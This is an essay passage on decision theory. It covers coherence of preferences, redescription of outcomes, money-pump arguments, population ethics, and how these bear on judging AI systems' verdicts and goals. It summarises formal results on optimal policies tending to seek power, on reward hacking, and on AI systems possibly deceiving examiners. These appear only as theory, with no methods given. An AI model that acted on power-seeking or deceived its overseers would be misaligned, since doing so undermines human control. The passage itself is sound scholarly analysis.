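Even when states are described coarsely, an agent's behavior alone can't show that its preferences are incoherent. Suppose a robot can reach room A or room B from either of two corridors, and the corridor makes no difference to anything afterwards. It goes to A from one corridor and to B from the other. These choices can't both reflect strict preferences, since one would make A better than B and the other would make B better than A. Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a general result of this kind about policies, which are rules for what to do in every state. When rewards depend only on states, some sets of policies can never be exactly the optimal ones, because they would imply incoherent preferences over states. But if A and B are equally good, every choice between them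 is optimal. To show that the robot is incoherent, we would need to know that it isn't indifferent between the rooms, and its movements don't show that.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a similar pair of results for rewards that depend on the state and the action taken in it. Any policy is optimal for some reward function, but not every ranking of the available policies matches one. In an example with four policies, a symmetry halves the number of strict rankings to consider to 12, and only six of those match any reward function. An agent's behavior alone therefore can't rule out that it is maximizing some reward function, but its ranking of all the policies, including those it doesn't follow, sometimes can.

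Scoring states does make some behavior more likely, and Grace's argument from probability needs a result like this. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) starts from uncertainty about an agent's reward function and examines which actions are optimal for more of the possible functions. For example, suppose a robot chooses between two buttons, twice. If it presses left first, it enters a closet where the buttons do nothing. If it presses right first, it enters a hall where one button leads to the kitchen and the other to the garden.

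Suppose we score the three final places at random, drawing each score from the same distribution. Each place is equally likely to score highest, so pressing right first is optimal two times in three. If we instead score the four possible sequences of presses this way, neither first move is favored, because two sequences begin with left and two with right. The robot is coherent in both cases. Its tendency to keep its options open comes from the assumption that places matter and button presses don't.

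### Aims that are simple enough to be useful

Fernandez proposes a restriction based on prediction, under which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. He grants that the twitching robot maximizes a utility function, but thinks this is a useless way to think about it, because the function assigns 1 to "whatever the robot does" and so can't be used to predict what it will do.

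The "best" way to predict a system can mean the quickest or the shortest. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what you would do if you were trying to win. For the robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and then looks up which event scores 1. The chess program therefore has a goal in Fernandez's sense, while the robot and the bottle cap don't. Having a simple utility function isn't enough to pass Fernandez's test. A system that always takes the option labeled "A" maximizes a very simple function, the number of times it takes "A", but printing "A" predicts it just as well, so it fails too.

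Shah replied that the test is too broad to identify dangerous systems. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, but those laptops aren't going to take over the world. Another reader pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI is best treated as a maximizer, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives us.

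For a given observer, Fernandez's test distinguishes systems that have aims from systems that don't. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity doesn't reveal what those aims are. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function from their behavior. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer both the reward function R and the planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

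Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most of us would say that he wants money and overestimates small chances, or that he enjoys the suspense. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these explanations also fit, whatever his policy is:

- He is perfectly rational, and what he wants at each moment is to do exactly what he does. This reward function gives 1 to the action he takes and 0 to any other, just as Shah's does.
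- He wants nothing at all, and his planner produces the same behavior for every reward function.
- He hates everything he does, and he is perfectly irrational, so he always picks the action he likes least.

Every reward function fits the man's behavior, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π is compatible with all of them. Further observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what he would do in every situation, and the explanations agree on all of it. A machine acting for him could do very badly. Whatever it did, it could not rule out a reward function under which it would fall short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake under any reward function.

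When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Since the behavior can be computed from p and R, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The three strange explanations are nearly that simple, because a few lines of code turn the policy into any of them. The reasonable explanation also has to specify which of the man's actions are mistakes, and they argue that this makes it longer. Simplicity also doesn't settle whether he likes or dislikes money. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so an explanation in which he dislikes money is about as short as "he likes money and pursues it with these biases."

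The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could express the reasonable explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim it only for reasonable languages, and call it semi-formal. They conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observing behavior. They say humans must share many of these assumptions, because we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

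Likewise, when an AI's verdicts form a circle, the AI may be reasoning badly from reasonable values, or it may be reasoning perfectly from values that distinguish cases the examiner treats as the same.

### Maurice stays at home

John Broome, who holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", asked which distinctions between outcomes a person may draw. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells an example from Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. A man called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would choose Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

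Suppose a man prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, but he has a sensible explanation. Choosing Rome over mountaineering seems cultured to him, while staying home seems cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. If we treat staying home when he could have gone to Rome (H₁) and staying home when he could have gone mountaineering (H₂) as different outcomes, his preferences become H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂, which is not circular.

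Sen gave a more everyday example, which Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but given a big apple and a small one, you politely take the small one. Few people would call these choices irrational. Taking the big apple and leaving your friend an orange is different from taking it and leaving her the small apple.

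Filipović contrasts Maurice with an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes or hates the idea of buying one company's shares when the alternative is another's. He can remove the circle as Maurice did, by splitting Fiat into "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen". Anyone with circular preferences can do the same, so if Herb may do it, transitivity rules out no preferences at all.

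### Required indifference

Broome saw two ways to stop Herb without stopping Maurice. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in that way. Broome thought the two rules were essentially equivalent.

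The second rule shows most clearly that transitivity constrains choices only when some outcomes must count as equally good. Maurice's three choices commit him to H₁ ≻ H₂. If staying at home is equally good whatever he turned down, rationality requires H₁ ~ H₂, which contradicts H₁ ≻ H₂, so his preferences are irrational. Without that requirement, his choices are consistent with transitivity. Likewise, transitivity rules out no choices among the 72 outcomes at the start until someone says that "(0,2) when the alternative is (1,1)" and "(0,2) when the alternative is (1,0)" are equally good.

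If H₁ and H₂ are equally good, then refusing the mountains doesn't make an evening at home any worse. Someone who thinks cowardice is bad will deny this. So requiring indifference between H₁ and H₂ is itself a judgment about what matters, and transitivity has no content without that requirement. Broome argues that if it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could go mountaineering, that makes staying at home worse, and Maurice may take it into account. By contrast, turning down other shares doesn't make Herb's shares any worse, because they earn the same return either way.

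Broome directed this argument at followers of David Hume. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Broome's 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes two kinds of Humean. The extreme Humean thinks that no pattern of preferences is irrational. The moderate Humean thinks that any single preference is acceptable but that some combinations aren't, and most decision theorists hold something like this view. Broome concludes that the moderate view is unstable, because a moderate who wants transitivity to exclude some pattern of choices must say that reason requires indifference between some outcomes, and therefore that a single preference between them is irrational.

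Tests of AI judges contain such requirements, usually without stating them. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent because its verdict changed with the order of the options, they assumed, uncontroversially, that an option is no better for being listed first. The three military targets are a harder case. An AI that ranks them in a circle could say that destroying the religious site is worse when the alternative was to hit the soldiers than when it was to hit the tanks. To reject this excuse, an examiner has to hold that a commander's alternatives make no difference to how wrong a strike is. That may well be right, but it is an ethical claim that the AI's answers can't confirm.

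### Other ways to draw the line

Filipović thinks that Broome's rule fails because nobody can say which differences count without begging the question. In his altered version of Maurice's story, Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying home because at home he would only watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real thing. If feeling silly makes staying home worse, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairs of shares shouldn't count too, since both are bad feelings about a rejected alternative. If it doesn't, someone has to explain why Maurice's feelings are irrelevant to how good his evening is.

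Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in only some areas of life. Herb would then be at fault for violating it, since maximizing returns is the sort of task where it applies, but Maurice would not. This keeps the requirement strong where it holds, though somebody still has to determine where that is.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking whether Maurice cares which option he turns down when he stays at home, or just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering, which is a choice he could never face. If he would, his other choices fit a consistent set of preferences, but if he has no such preference, they are irrational.

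Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails the test because she doesn't prefer staying at home when she could have gone to Rome to mountaineering, yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. In her case, Rome is the outcome to split. Dreier could reply by testing every outcome in the circle, but then a person would have to consider many impossible choices before she could call herself rational.

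An examiner can put Dreier's question to a language model much more easily than to Maurice. The examiner has to ask it before the model learns that its verdicts form a cycle, since otherwise the model could supply whatever preference removes the cycle. Even then, the test would show only that the distinction is part of the model's stated values. Herb would also pass if he sincerely cared about pairs of shares.

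Mamou's own answer is that decision theory can't settle whether the options are described correctly, so that has to be judged from outside the theory. The theory assumes that the description already includes everything the person cares about, and its axioms apply to any description. Broome would agree that the axioms can't settle the question, but he thinks that reason can.

### Writing any moral theory as maximization

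We can also redescribe outcomes to fit moral theories. Consequentialism is the view that we should always bring about the best available outcome. Its critics hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, such as breaking a promise in order to stop two other people from breaking theirs. Dreier suggested in a 1993 article that we can turn a theory on which such acts are wrong into a form of consequentialism by counting whatever matters morally according to the theory as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then a broken promise is a bad result. The philosopher Douglas Portmore similarly argues that for any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory, some version of consequentialism counts exactly the same acts as right and wrong.

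If the theory only counts broken promises, Ana should break hers to prevent two others from being broken. To say that she should keep it, the rewritten theory has to give each person her own ranking. Suppose that in Ana's ranking a promise broken by Ana counts −3 and a promise broken by anyone else counts −1. If she keeps her promise and the other two people break theirs, the result is −2, which is better than −3, so she should keep it. In Ben's ranking, a promise broken by Ben counts −3. With these numbers Ana should break her promise to prevent four others from being broken, which many people would accept. If a promise is absolute, no number of other people's promises can outweigh hers. Such a theory can still rank outcomes, but its ranking of lotteries may violate continuity. Continuity requires that some small enough risk of Ana's breaking her promise be worth taking to make sure that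 the others keep theirs, and an absolutist may refuse any risk.

Portmore thinks the rewriting is worthwhile because it keeps the attractive idea that doing what is best can't be wrong, and still agrees with common moral opinion. Critics reply that "best in Ana's ranking" is a technical phrase with little connection to what people mean by a good outcome. Either way, the rewriting doesn't change the verdicts. Whoever rewrote the theory chose the −3 because Ana was already supposed to keep her promise, much as Shah's utility function assigns 1 to twitching because the robot already twitches.

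Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories can't be rewritten as consequentialist if we take "maximizing the good" seriously. He breaks consequentialism down into three conditions and shows that each one rules out some theories. The first is that everyone must share one ranking of outcomes, because there is only one good to maximize. This excludes the theory about Ana's and Ben's promises, as well as egoism, which tells each person to do what is best for himself. Another condition is that there are no moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top, so a theory that allows dilemmas doesn't maximize anything.

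Brown calls the remaining condition dominance, in a sense of his own. In effect, it requires verdicts about different sets of options to fit the same ranking. A 2017 case from the philosopher Joe Horton shows how plausible verdicts can fail to do so. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and you will lose both your arms if you go in. If you can reach only one child, most people think you may save her but may also stay outside, since the sacrifice is so great. If you can reach both, you may still stay outside, and you may save both, but it would be wrong to save only one when you could have saved the other with no further sacrifice.

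If the permissible options are always the highest-ranked ones, then staying outside and saving one child are equally good in the first situation, but saving one child is worse than staying outside in the second. No single ranking can include both judgments. The way out is to do what Maurice did and treat saving one child when you could have saved two as a different outcome from saving the only child you could reach. In both outcomes the same child lives, the same child dies and you lose your arms, so anyone who treats them as different must hold that an outcome can be worse because of what you could have done instead.

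## What the money pump shows about circular preferences

A trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and he accepts that A is the same thing whenever he holds it. He starts with A. A dealer offers him C in exchange for A and one cent. He prefers C, so he agrees. The dealer then offers B for C and a cent, and finally A for B and a cent. After three swaps, each for something he preferred, the trader holds A again and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call him a money pump because the dealer can now repeat the cycle.

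In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tells a story about a job offer in 1955. A candidate can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the better title when the difference in pay is $500, but the higher pay when the difference is $1,000. None of these comparisons is silly by itself, but a corrupt dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he has his original contract and is $60 poorer.

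The money pump works only on people who will pay something to get what they prefer. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would still prefer it if it came with a small enough payment. This is true of most of us, but not of a trader who cares about money above all and uses everything else only to break ties.

### A trader who sees the offers coming

A dealer who knows more than his customers can take money from sensible people, so the pump reveals something about the trader's preferences only if the trader knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. But then he can reason backwards. If he gets as far as the third offer, he will accept it and finish with A, three cents poorer. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to that same result, while refusing it leaves him with C, one cent poorer. He prefers that, so he will refuse. The first offer is then a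 choice between keeping A and getting C for a cent, and he takes C. He has paid one cent for something he prefers, and the dealer gets nothing more.

Gustafsson accepts that a trader with foresight can avoid this pump, and replaces it with one he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The trader holds A and knows that the dealer will make up to three offers. Once the trader accepts one, the dealer makes no more.

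1. Pay one cent and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The trader could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But he prefers C to A, so he would accept C at the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B. He prefers A to B even when A costs a cent, so he accepts the first offer and pays a cent to keep A.

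One objection to backward reasoning is that in some sequences it works only if the trader trusts himself to choose sensibly even after he has just done something foolish. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need that assumption. Suppose that sensible choices could take him as far as the third offer. He would accept C there, so refusing B at the second offer was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that they could take him only as far as the second offer. He would accept B there, so refusing to pay the cent was a mistake, which is again a contradiction. The only sensible choice left is to pay. Gustafsson extends the sequence so that the trader pays over a million dollars to keep A, as long as adding the same sum to two options never changes which he prefers.

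Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, so his argument doesn't require anyone to meet such a dealer. His reason is that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet.

### A trader who keeps to a plan

A trader might avoid the money pump by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that Gustafsson's traders seem to have no memory, when they could look at the full sequence of offers and act accordingly.

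The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the trader has to choose between A and C and prefers C. Gustafsson holds that a choice should depend only on the options still open. He considers several ways in which the trader might stick to his plan:

- He refuses C although he prefers it. He then acts against a preference that was supposed to include everything he cares about.
- Making the plan changes his preferences, so that he no longer wants C. His ranking is then no longer circular, and the argument has succeeded.
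- Making the plan leaves him unable to accept C. He then has an option that the original problem didn't include, and the dealer could make it too expensive to use.
- He cares about keeping to plans, or about not being pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, since his reasons for the plan no longer apply once the earlier offers have gone.

Gustafsson's reply to the trader who cares about plans relies on Broome's rule for deciding which outcomes count as different. Without that rule, the trader could treat "A for a cent when I could have had it free" as a new outcome that he dislikes. So we have to settle which outcomes count as the same before the argument starts.

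One can reasonably doubt that only the options still open matter. The trader who keeps to his plan ends up with A and all his money, which he prefers to what Gustafsson's sensible trader gets. But to keep to the plan, he has to turn down something he wants.

### Gaps between options

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a circle of strict preferences. For example, a coffee drinker might rank each cup equal to the next, slightly sweeter one, but prefer the unsweetened first cup to the thousandth. If he doesn't look ahead, a dealer can still pump him for money by paying him a tiny bonus to accept each sweeter cup, then charging him more than all the bonuses combined to get the first one back. If he does look ahead, Gustafsson's argument also needs completeness, so the case for transitivity depends on the case for completeness.

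In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent with a gap in her preferences. She can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg.

Suppose she owns the egg, swaps it for the album, and then gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she has lost a dollar. Unlike the trader with circular preferences, she could have refused either swap without giving up anything she preferred.

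Gustafsson tries to show that gaps can also force a loss. The second swap can't be a mistake, he argues, because it depends only on the options still open, and she has no preference between those. But making both swaps is a mistake, so the first swap must be the mistake, even if she would never have made the second. She should therefore avoid any position from which she might reasonably go on to something worse than she could have had, unless it could also lead to something better. He then uses this caution against her. A dealer makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

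1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg and a dollar for the album.

At the fourth offer she could choose either option, so she might end up with the album minus a dollar. If she is cautious, she will therefore take the album at the third offer. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between the album and the egg minus two dollars, and again she could choose either. So if she is cautious, she will pay one dollar at the first offer, because otherwise she might pay two.

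A commenter on Thornley's post thought that this caution would make sense for a tie but not for a preference gap. If the egg and the album were exactly equal to her, a small risk of losing a dollar could decide her choice. But even a whole dollar doesn't decide it, so it would be odd if a small chance of losing one did. This seems right, and without the caution the four offers do her no harm.

### A rule for agents with gaps

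Thornley argued against a common claim in AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, and it isn't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments do show that some people will accept bets that are sure to lose, but the fault lies in their degrees of belief, not their preferences.

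The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

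Thornley also proposed a rule that protects such an agent: never choose an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. When the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, she turns down the egg, so she won't later accept the egg minus a dollar. She can also refuse all four of Gustafsson's offers. By the fourth offer she has turned down the album, so the rule stops her from accepting the album minus a dollar, and she keeps the egg without paying.

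The rule never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she thinks ahead. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and she prefers B. The rule can go against this preference only by forbidding B, which it does only if B is worse than A. But C is worse than B, so by transitivity C is also worse than A. Both remaining options are then worse than A, so if she had thought ahead she would have taken A and never faced this choice.

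This proof fails for the trader with circular preferences. If he follows the rule in the Upfront Money Pump, he refuses the first two offers. Because he has turned down B, the rule doesn't let him take C, which he considers worse than B, so he keeps A and loses nothing. But he prefers C to A, so following the rule makes him act against a preference.

Gustafsson would object that the options an agent turned down earlier give it no reason to choose one way or another now. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what reason requires, whereas people who worry about AI want to know what advanced systems will do. Since the rule protects an agent with gaps in its preferences and has no downside for it, a system might well follow it.

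Thornley had to amend the rule. Suppose an agent chooses one lottery over another, her lottery pays badly, and someone then offers her the other lottery minus a dollar, which is now better than what she holds. The original rule forbids both accepting the offer and keeping what she has, because both are worse than the lottery she turned down. Thornley now applies the rule only when no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

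### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a theorem about coherence, and that the post's title is therefore false. Thornley didn't mind them using "coherence theorem" that way, because the claim he denied is about dominated strategies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays Thornley had criticized, offered to supply the missing theorem. He would take pennies from agents with circular preferences, and he would swap options across other agents' preference gaps in whichever direction completed a money pump. He argued that this would establish transitivity and completeness, and that the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the proof. Thornley answered that taking pennies rules out circular preferences but not every violation of transitivity, and that his rule prevents the swaps.

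Yudkowsky also pointed out that agents can lose by missing free money as well as by paying. This is a good objection to John Wentworth's earlier suggestion to trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under Wentworth's policy she refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. Someone who looks ahead would make the first swap, since it could lead to something better than the egg and nothing worse.

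Another commenter argued that an agent following Thornley's rule will eventually seem to have complete preferences. Once it has kept the egg and turned down the album, it must act as if it prefers the egg to the album minus a dollar. Thornley agreed that the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete after enough varied choices, though this might take a very long time. Meanwhile, the agent could still choose either the egg or the album plus a dollar. So two agents with the same gaps in their preferences could end up acting on different rankings, depending on which offers each received first.

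Thornley was less comfortable with an agent who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If she takes C, a dealer will sell her B for a cent and then A for another. She foresees this, so she would pay one cent to have A from the start. Yet if the dealer promised to make no further offers, she might take C. She is paying to have fewer options, which Thornley was inclined to call irrational, though not a dominated strategy. He added that he had become less sure that we should assume an AI knows in advance which trades it will be offered. Without that assumption, a simple money pump can exploit her.

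His rule also doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose an agent scores things for beauty and for sentiment, and prefers one thing to another only if it scores higher on one scale and no lower on the other. A dealer tosses a coin to decide which of two swaps to offer her. One adds three points of beauty and removes one of sentiment, and the other adds three points of sentiment and removes one of beauty. After the toss she has a gap between swapping and not swapping, so she may refuse. The rule allows this because she hasn't turned anything down earlier. But accepting whichever swap comes up gains her one point on each scale on average, so before the toss she prefers the plan of accepting. To keep to that plan, she has to let gains on one scale make up for losses on the other, which closes some of her gaps.

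### Whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation

The argument about AI also assumes that advanced systems won't let themselves be money-pumped. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, expects developers and competition to make AI systems more competent and so push them away from preferences that a dealer could exploit. But he doubts this will remove such preferences entirely.

Company boards often decide by majority vote. If three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because these circular preferences seldom cost them much money or because voting has other benefits.

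Bales thinks that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. To run a pump, a dealer has to know an AI system's preferences and have the things it wants. A dealer that determined could instead use fraud, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Becoming immune also takes effort that could go into something else, such as a better understanding of financial markets, and choosing consistently among finely described options can take more computation than any system could carry out. Bales therefore expects AI systems to come closer to consistency mainly in situations they often meet, or where others could easily profit from them.

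He disagrees with Thornley on one point. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for predicting how an AI will behave, though he doesn't argue for this. Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however tiny the risk. This may be foolish, but the agent does avoid the risk in return for its penny.

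### Choosing a ranking

Suppose an AI with the trader's circular preferences wants to design a successor that can't be money-pumped. The successor has to lack at least one of the three preferences. In Bales's example, it prefers A to C, while the original prefers C to A. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the original considers worse. The same problem arises whichever preference the AI reverses.

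The money pump can't help an AI choose an order for A, B and C, because the only loss in the argument is a loss of money. The dealer relies on the trader preferring A to A minus a cent, which he can do whatever the three options are. The trader is equally safe from the dealer with any of the six strict orders.

The argument doesn't even show that the trader has to give up his circular preferences. One commenter on Thornley's post noted that the pump works only because the trader also minds losing money. If he cared more about his circular preferences than about the cents, he could keep those preferences and stop minding the loss. Few people would do this for three contracts, but someone might if the preferences concerned something much more important than money.

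### Moral verdicts

An AI that only gives moral verdicts can't lose money in a money pump, but people who act on its verdicts can. Suppose an AI advises a charity on which of three clinics to fund, and judges clinic A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Each transfer of the grant costs as much as one treatment. If the charity starts with A and follows the advice three times, it moves the grant to C, then to B, then back to A. It is then funding the same clinic with three fewer treatments, which the AI itself must judge worse than where the charity started.

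The money pump works only if the verdicts guide choices. Nobody can swap one historical massacre for another, so nobody can exploit a circular ranking of three massacres. Gustafsson faces a similar problem with preferences between options that nobody could ever choose between, such as Maurice's preference between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. He replaces that stay at home with another option that someone could choose and that rationality requires us to value equally, such as staying at home without being a coward. We could do the same with the massacres by imagining that all three still lie ahead and that someone can prevent only two. But this assumes that an event is equally bad whether it is in the future or the past, which is itself a moral claim.

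Even when a choice is possible, the money pump is an argument about preferences, and applying it to verdicts about what is better requires assuming that people should prefer whatever is better. If C were better than A, A better than B and B better than C, then someone who preferred as she should would have circular preferences, and could be led to pay for what she already had. If we are sure that no one can be morally required to have such preferences, we can conclude that at least one of the three verdicts is false.

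Philosophers who accept circular moral rankings can reject the assumption. They can say that "better" compares two outcomes at a time, and that what we should prefer among several is a separate question. They can also say that a belief may lose its holder money and still be true. The assumption is most plausible for verdicts that compare how good outcomes are for everyone involved. It is less plausible for verdicts about wrongness, since many people think Ana should keep her promise even when breaking it would have the better result.

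## Three verdicts on population size that cannot all stand

Ann and Bob existed in every outcome that the judge had to rank. Many choices also affect how many people will exist. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit used an argument called the mere addition paradox to show that a few natural verdicts about such choices form a cycle. The version below has three populations, and a welfare level above 0 means that a life is worth living for the person who lives it.

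| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 101, 10 at 41 | 1,420 | 71 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

The ten people in A also exist in A+, and the same twenty people exist in A+ and B.

**A+ is better than A.** The original ten are all slightly better off, and ten more people have lives worth living. Philosophers call the principle behind this verdict Dominance Addition. Huemer (2008) points out in *In Defence of Repugnance* that the verdict holds whether or not we count people who exist in only one of the two populations. If the ten extra people count, A+ is better for them too, and if they don't, it is still better for the original ten.

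**B is better than A+.** B has higher total and average welfare, shared equally. This verdict doesn't follow directly from dominance, because the better-off ten fall from 101 to 80. But we can get from A+ to B by sharing the welfare of A+ equally, which puts everyone at 71, and then giving everyone another 9. The first step could make things worse only if equality were bad in itself, which hardly anyone believes, and the second is an improvement by dominance.

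**A is better than B.** Everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B, and the ten people who exist in both have a fifth less welfare in B.

Strict verdicts on the three pairs can combine in eight ways, and transitivity rules out only the two that form circles. One is the circle above, and the other is that A beats A+, A+ beats B and B beats A, which has little appeal. The remaining six are the possible rankings of A, A+ and B. So if transitivity holds, at least one of the three attractive verdicts is wrong, but transitivity doesn't show which.

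### Repeating the step

The verdict that A beats B is probably the easiest to give up, since 80 is still a very good life. But the same reasoning applies to B. We can make its twenty people slightly better off, add twenty people with lower but worthwhile lives, and then choose an equal population of forty at 64, which is above the new average. Each round doubles the population and cuts the welfare level by a fifth. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at about 10.7, and after twenty, about 10.5 million at about 1.2. By transitivity, the last population is better than the ten people at 100.

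Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Huemer reaches it in one round of the argument. In his example, scaled down to start with ten people, A+ has ten people at welfare level 101 and 990 at level 1, and the equal population, Z, has 1,000 people at level 3.

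Many people who would accept that B beats A are sure that A beats Z. But transitivity constrains the verdicts in the longer argument even less than those in the short one. Twenty rounds involve 40 verdicts, and comparing the first population with the last adds a 41st, which completes the cycle. These verdicts can go 2^41 ways, or about 2.2 trillion, and transitivity again forbids only two.

### Accepting that the larger population is better

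Someone who ranks populations by total welfare, as utilitarians traditionally do, denies that A beats B and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer defends this view. He argues that Dominance Addition, the preference for equal shares and transitivity are each more certain than our reaction to Z, and that we have reasons to distrust that reaction:

- We may be asking which population we would rather belong to, which ignores how many people there are.
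- We can't imagine the difference between a million people and a billion.
- We underestimate how small quantities add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.
- We may mistake a life that is slightly good for one that is slightly bad.

These explanations are plausible, but our difficulty imagining large numbers doesn't explain everything. A thousand people are easy enough to imagine, yet many people still prefer ten people at 100 to a thousand at 3.

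The total view also has a worse implication. A population of ten people at −100 and 2,001 people at 1 has a total of 1,001, so on this view it is better than ten people at 100, whose total is 1,000. Arrhenius (2011) calls the general version of this the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. Someone could accept that Z is better than A and still reject this, for example by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness.

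### Rejecting one of the steps

The simplest way to deny that A+ beats A is to rank populations by average welfare, which falls from 100 in A to 71 in A+. But suppose we must add either ten people at 41 or one person at −10 to the ten people in A. The ten good lives lower the average to 70.5, and the one bad life lowers it only to 90. On the average view we should therefore add the person whose life is worse than no life at all. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

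The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed instead that a life adds its welfare minus a positive number, the critical level, so a life that is good for the person living it can still make the world worse. With a critical level of 10, A is worth 900, A+ 1,220 and B 1,400, so B still beats A. But the value of the populations in the series peaks after nine rounds, with 5,120 people at about 13.4, and then falls. Many people will find it attractive that the early rounds of the argument hold on this view and the Repugnant Conclusion does not. However, ten people at −100 are then worth −1,100 and 1,200 people at 9 are worth −1,200, so it would be better for ten people to live in torment than for 1,200 people to have lives they are glad to have.

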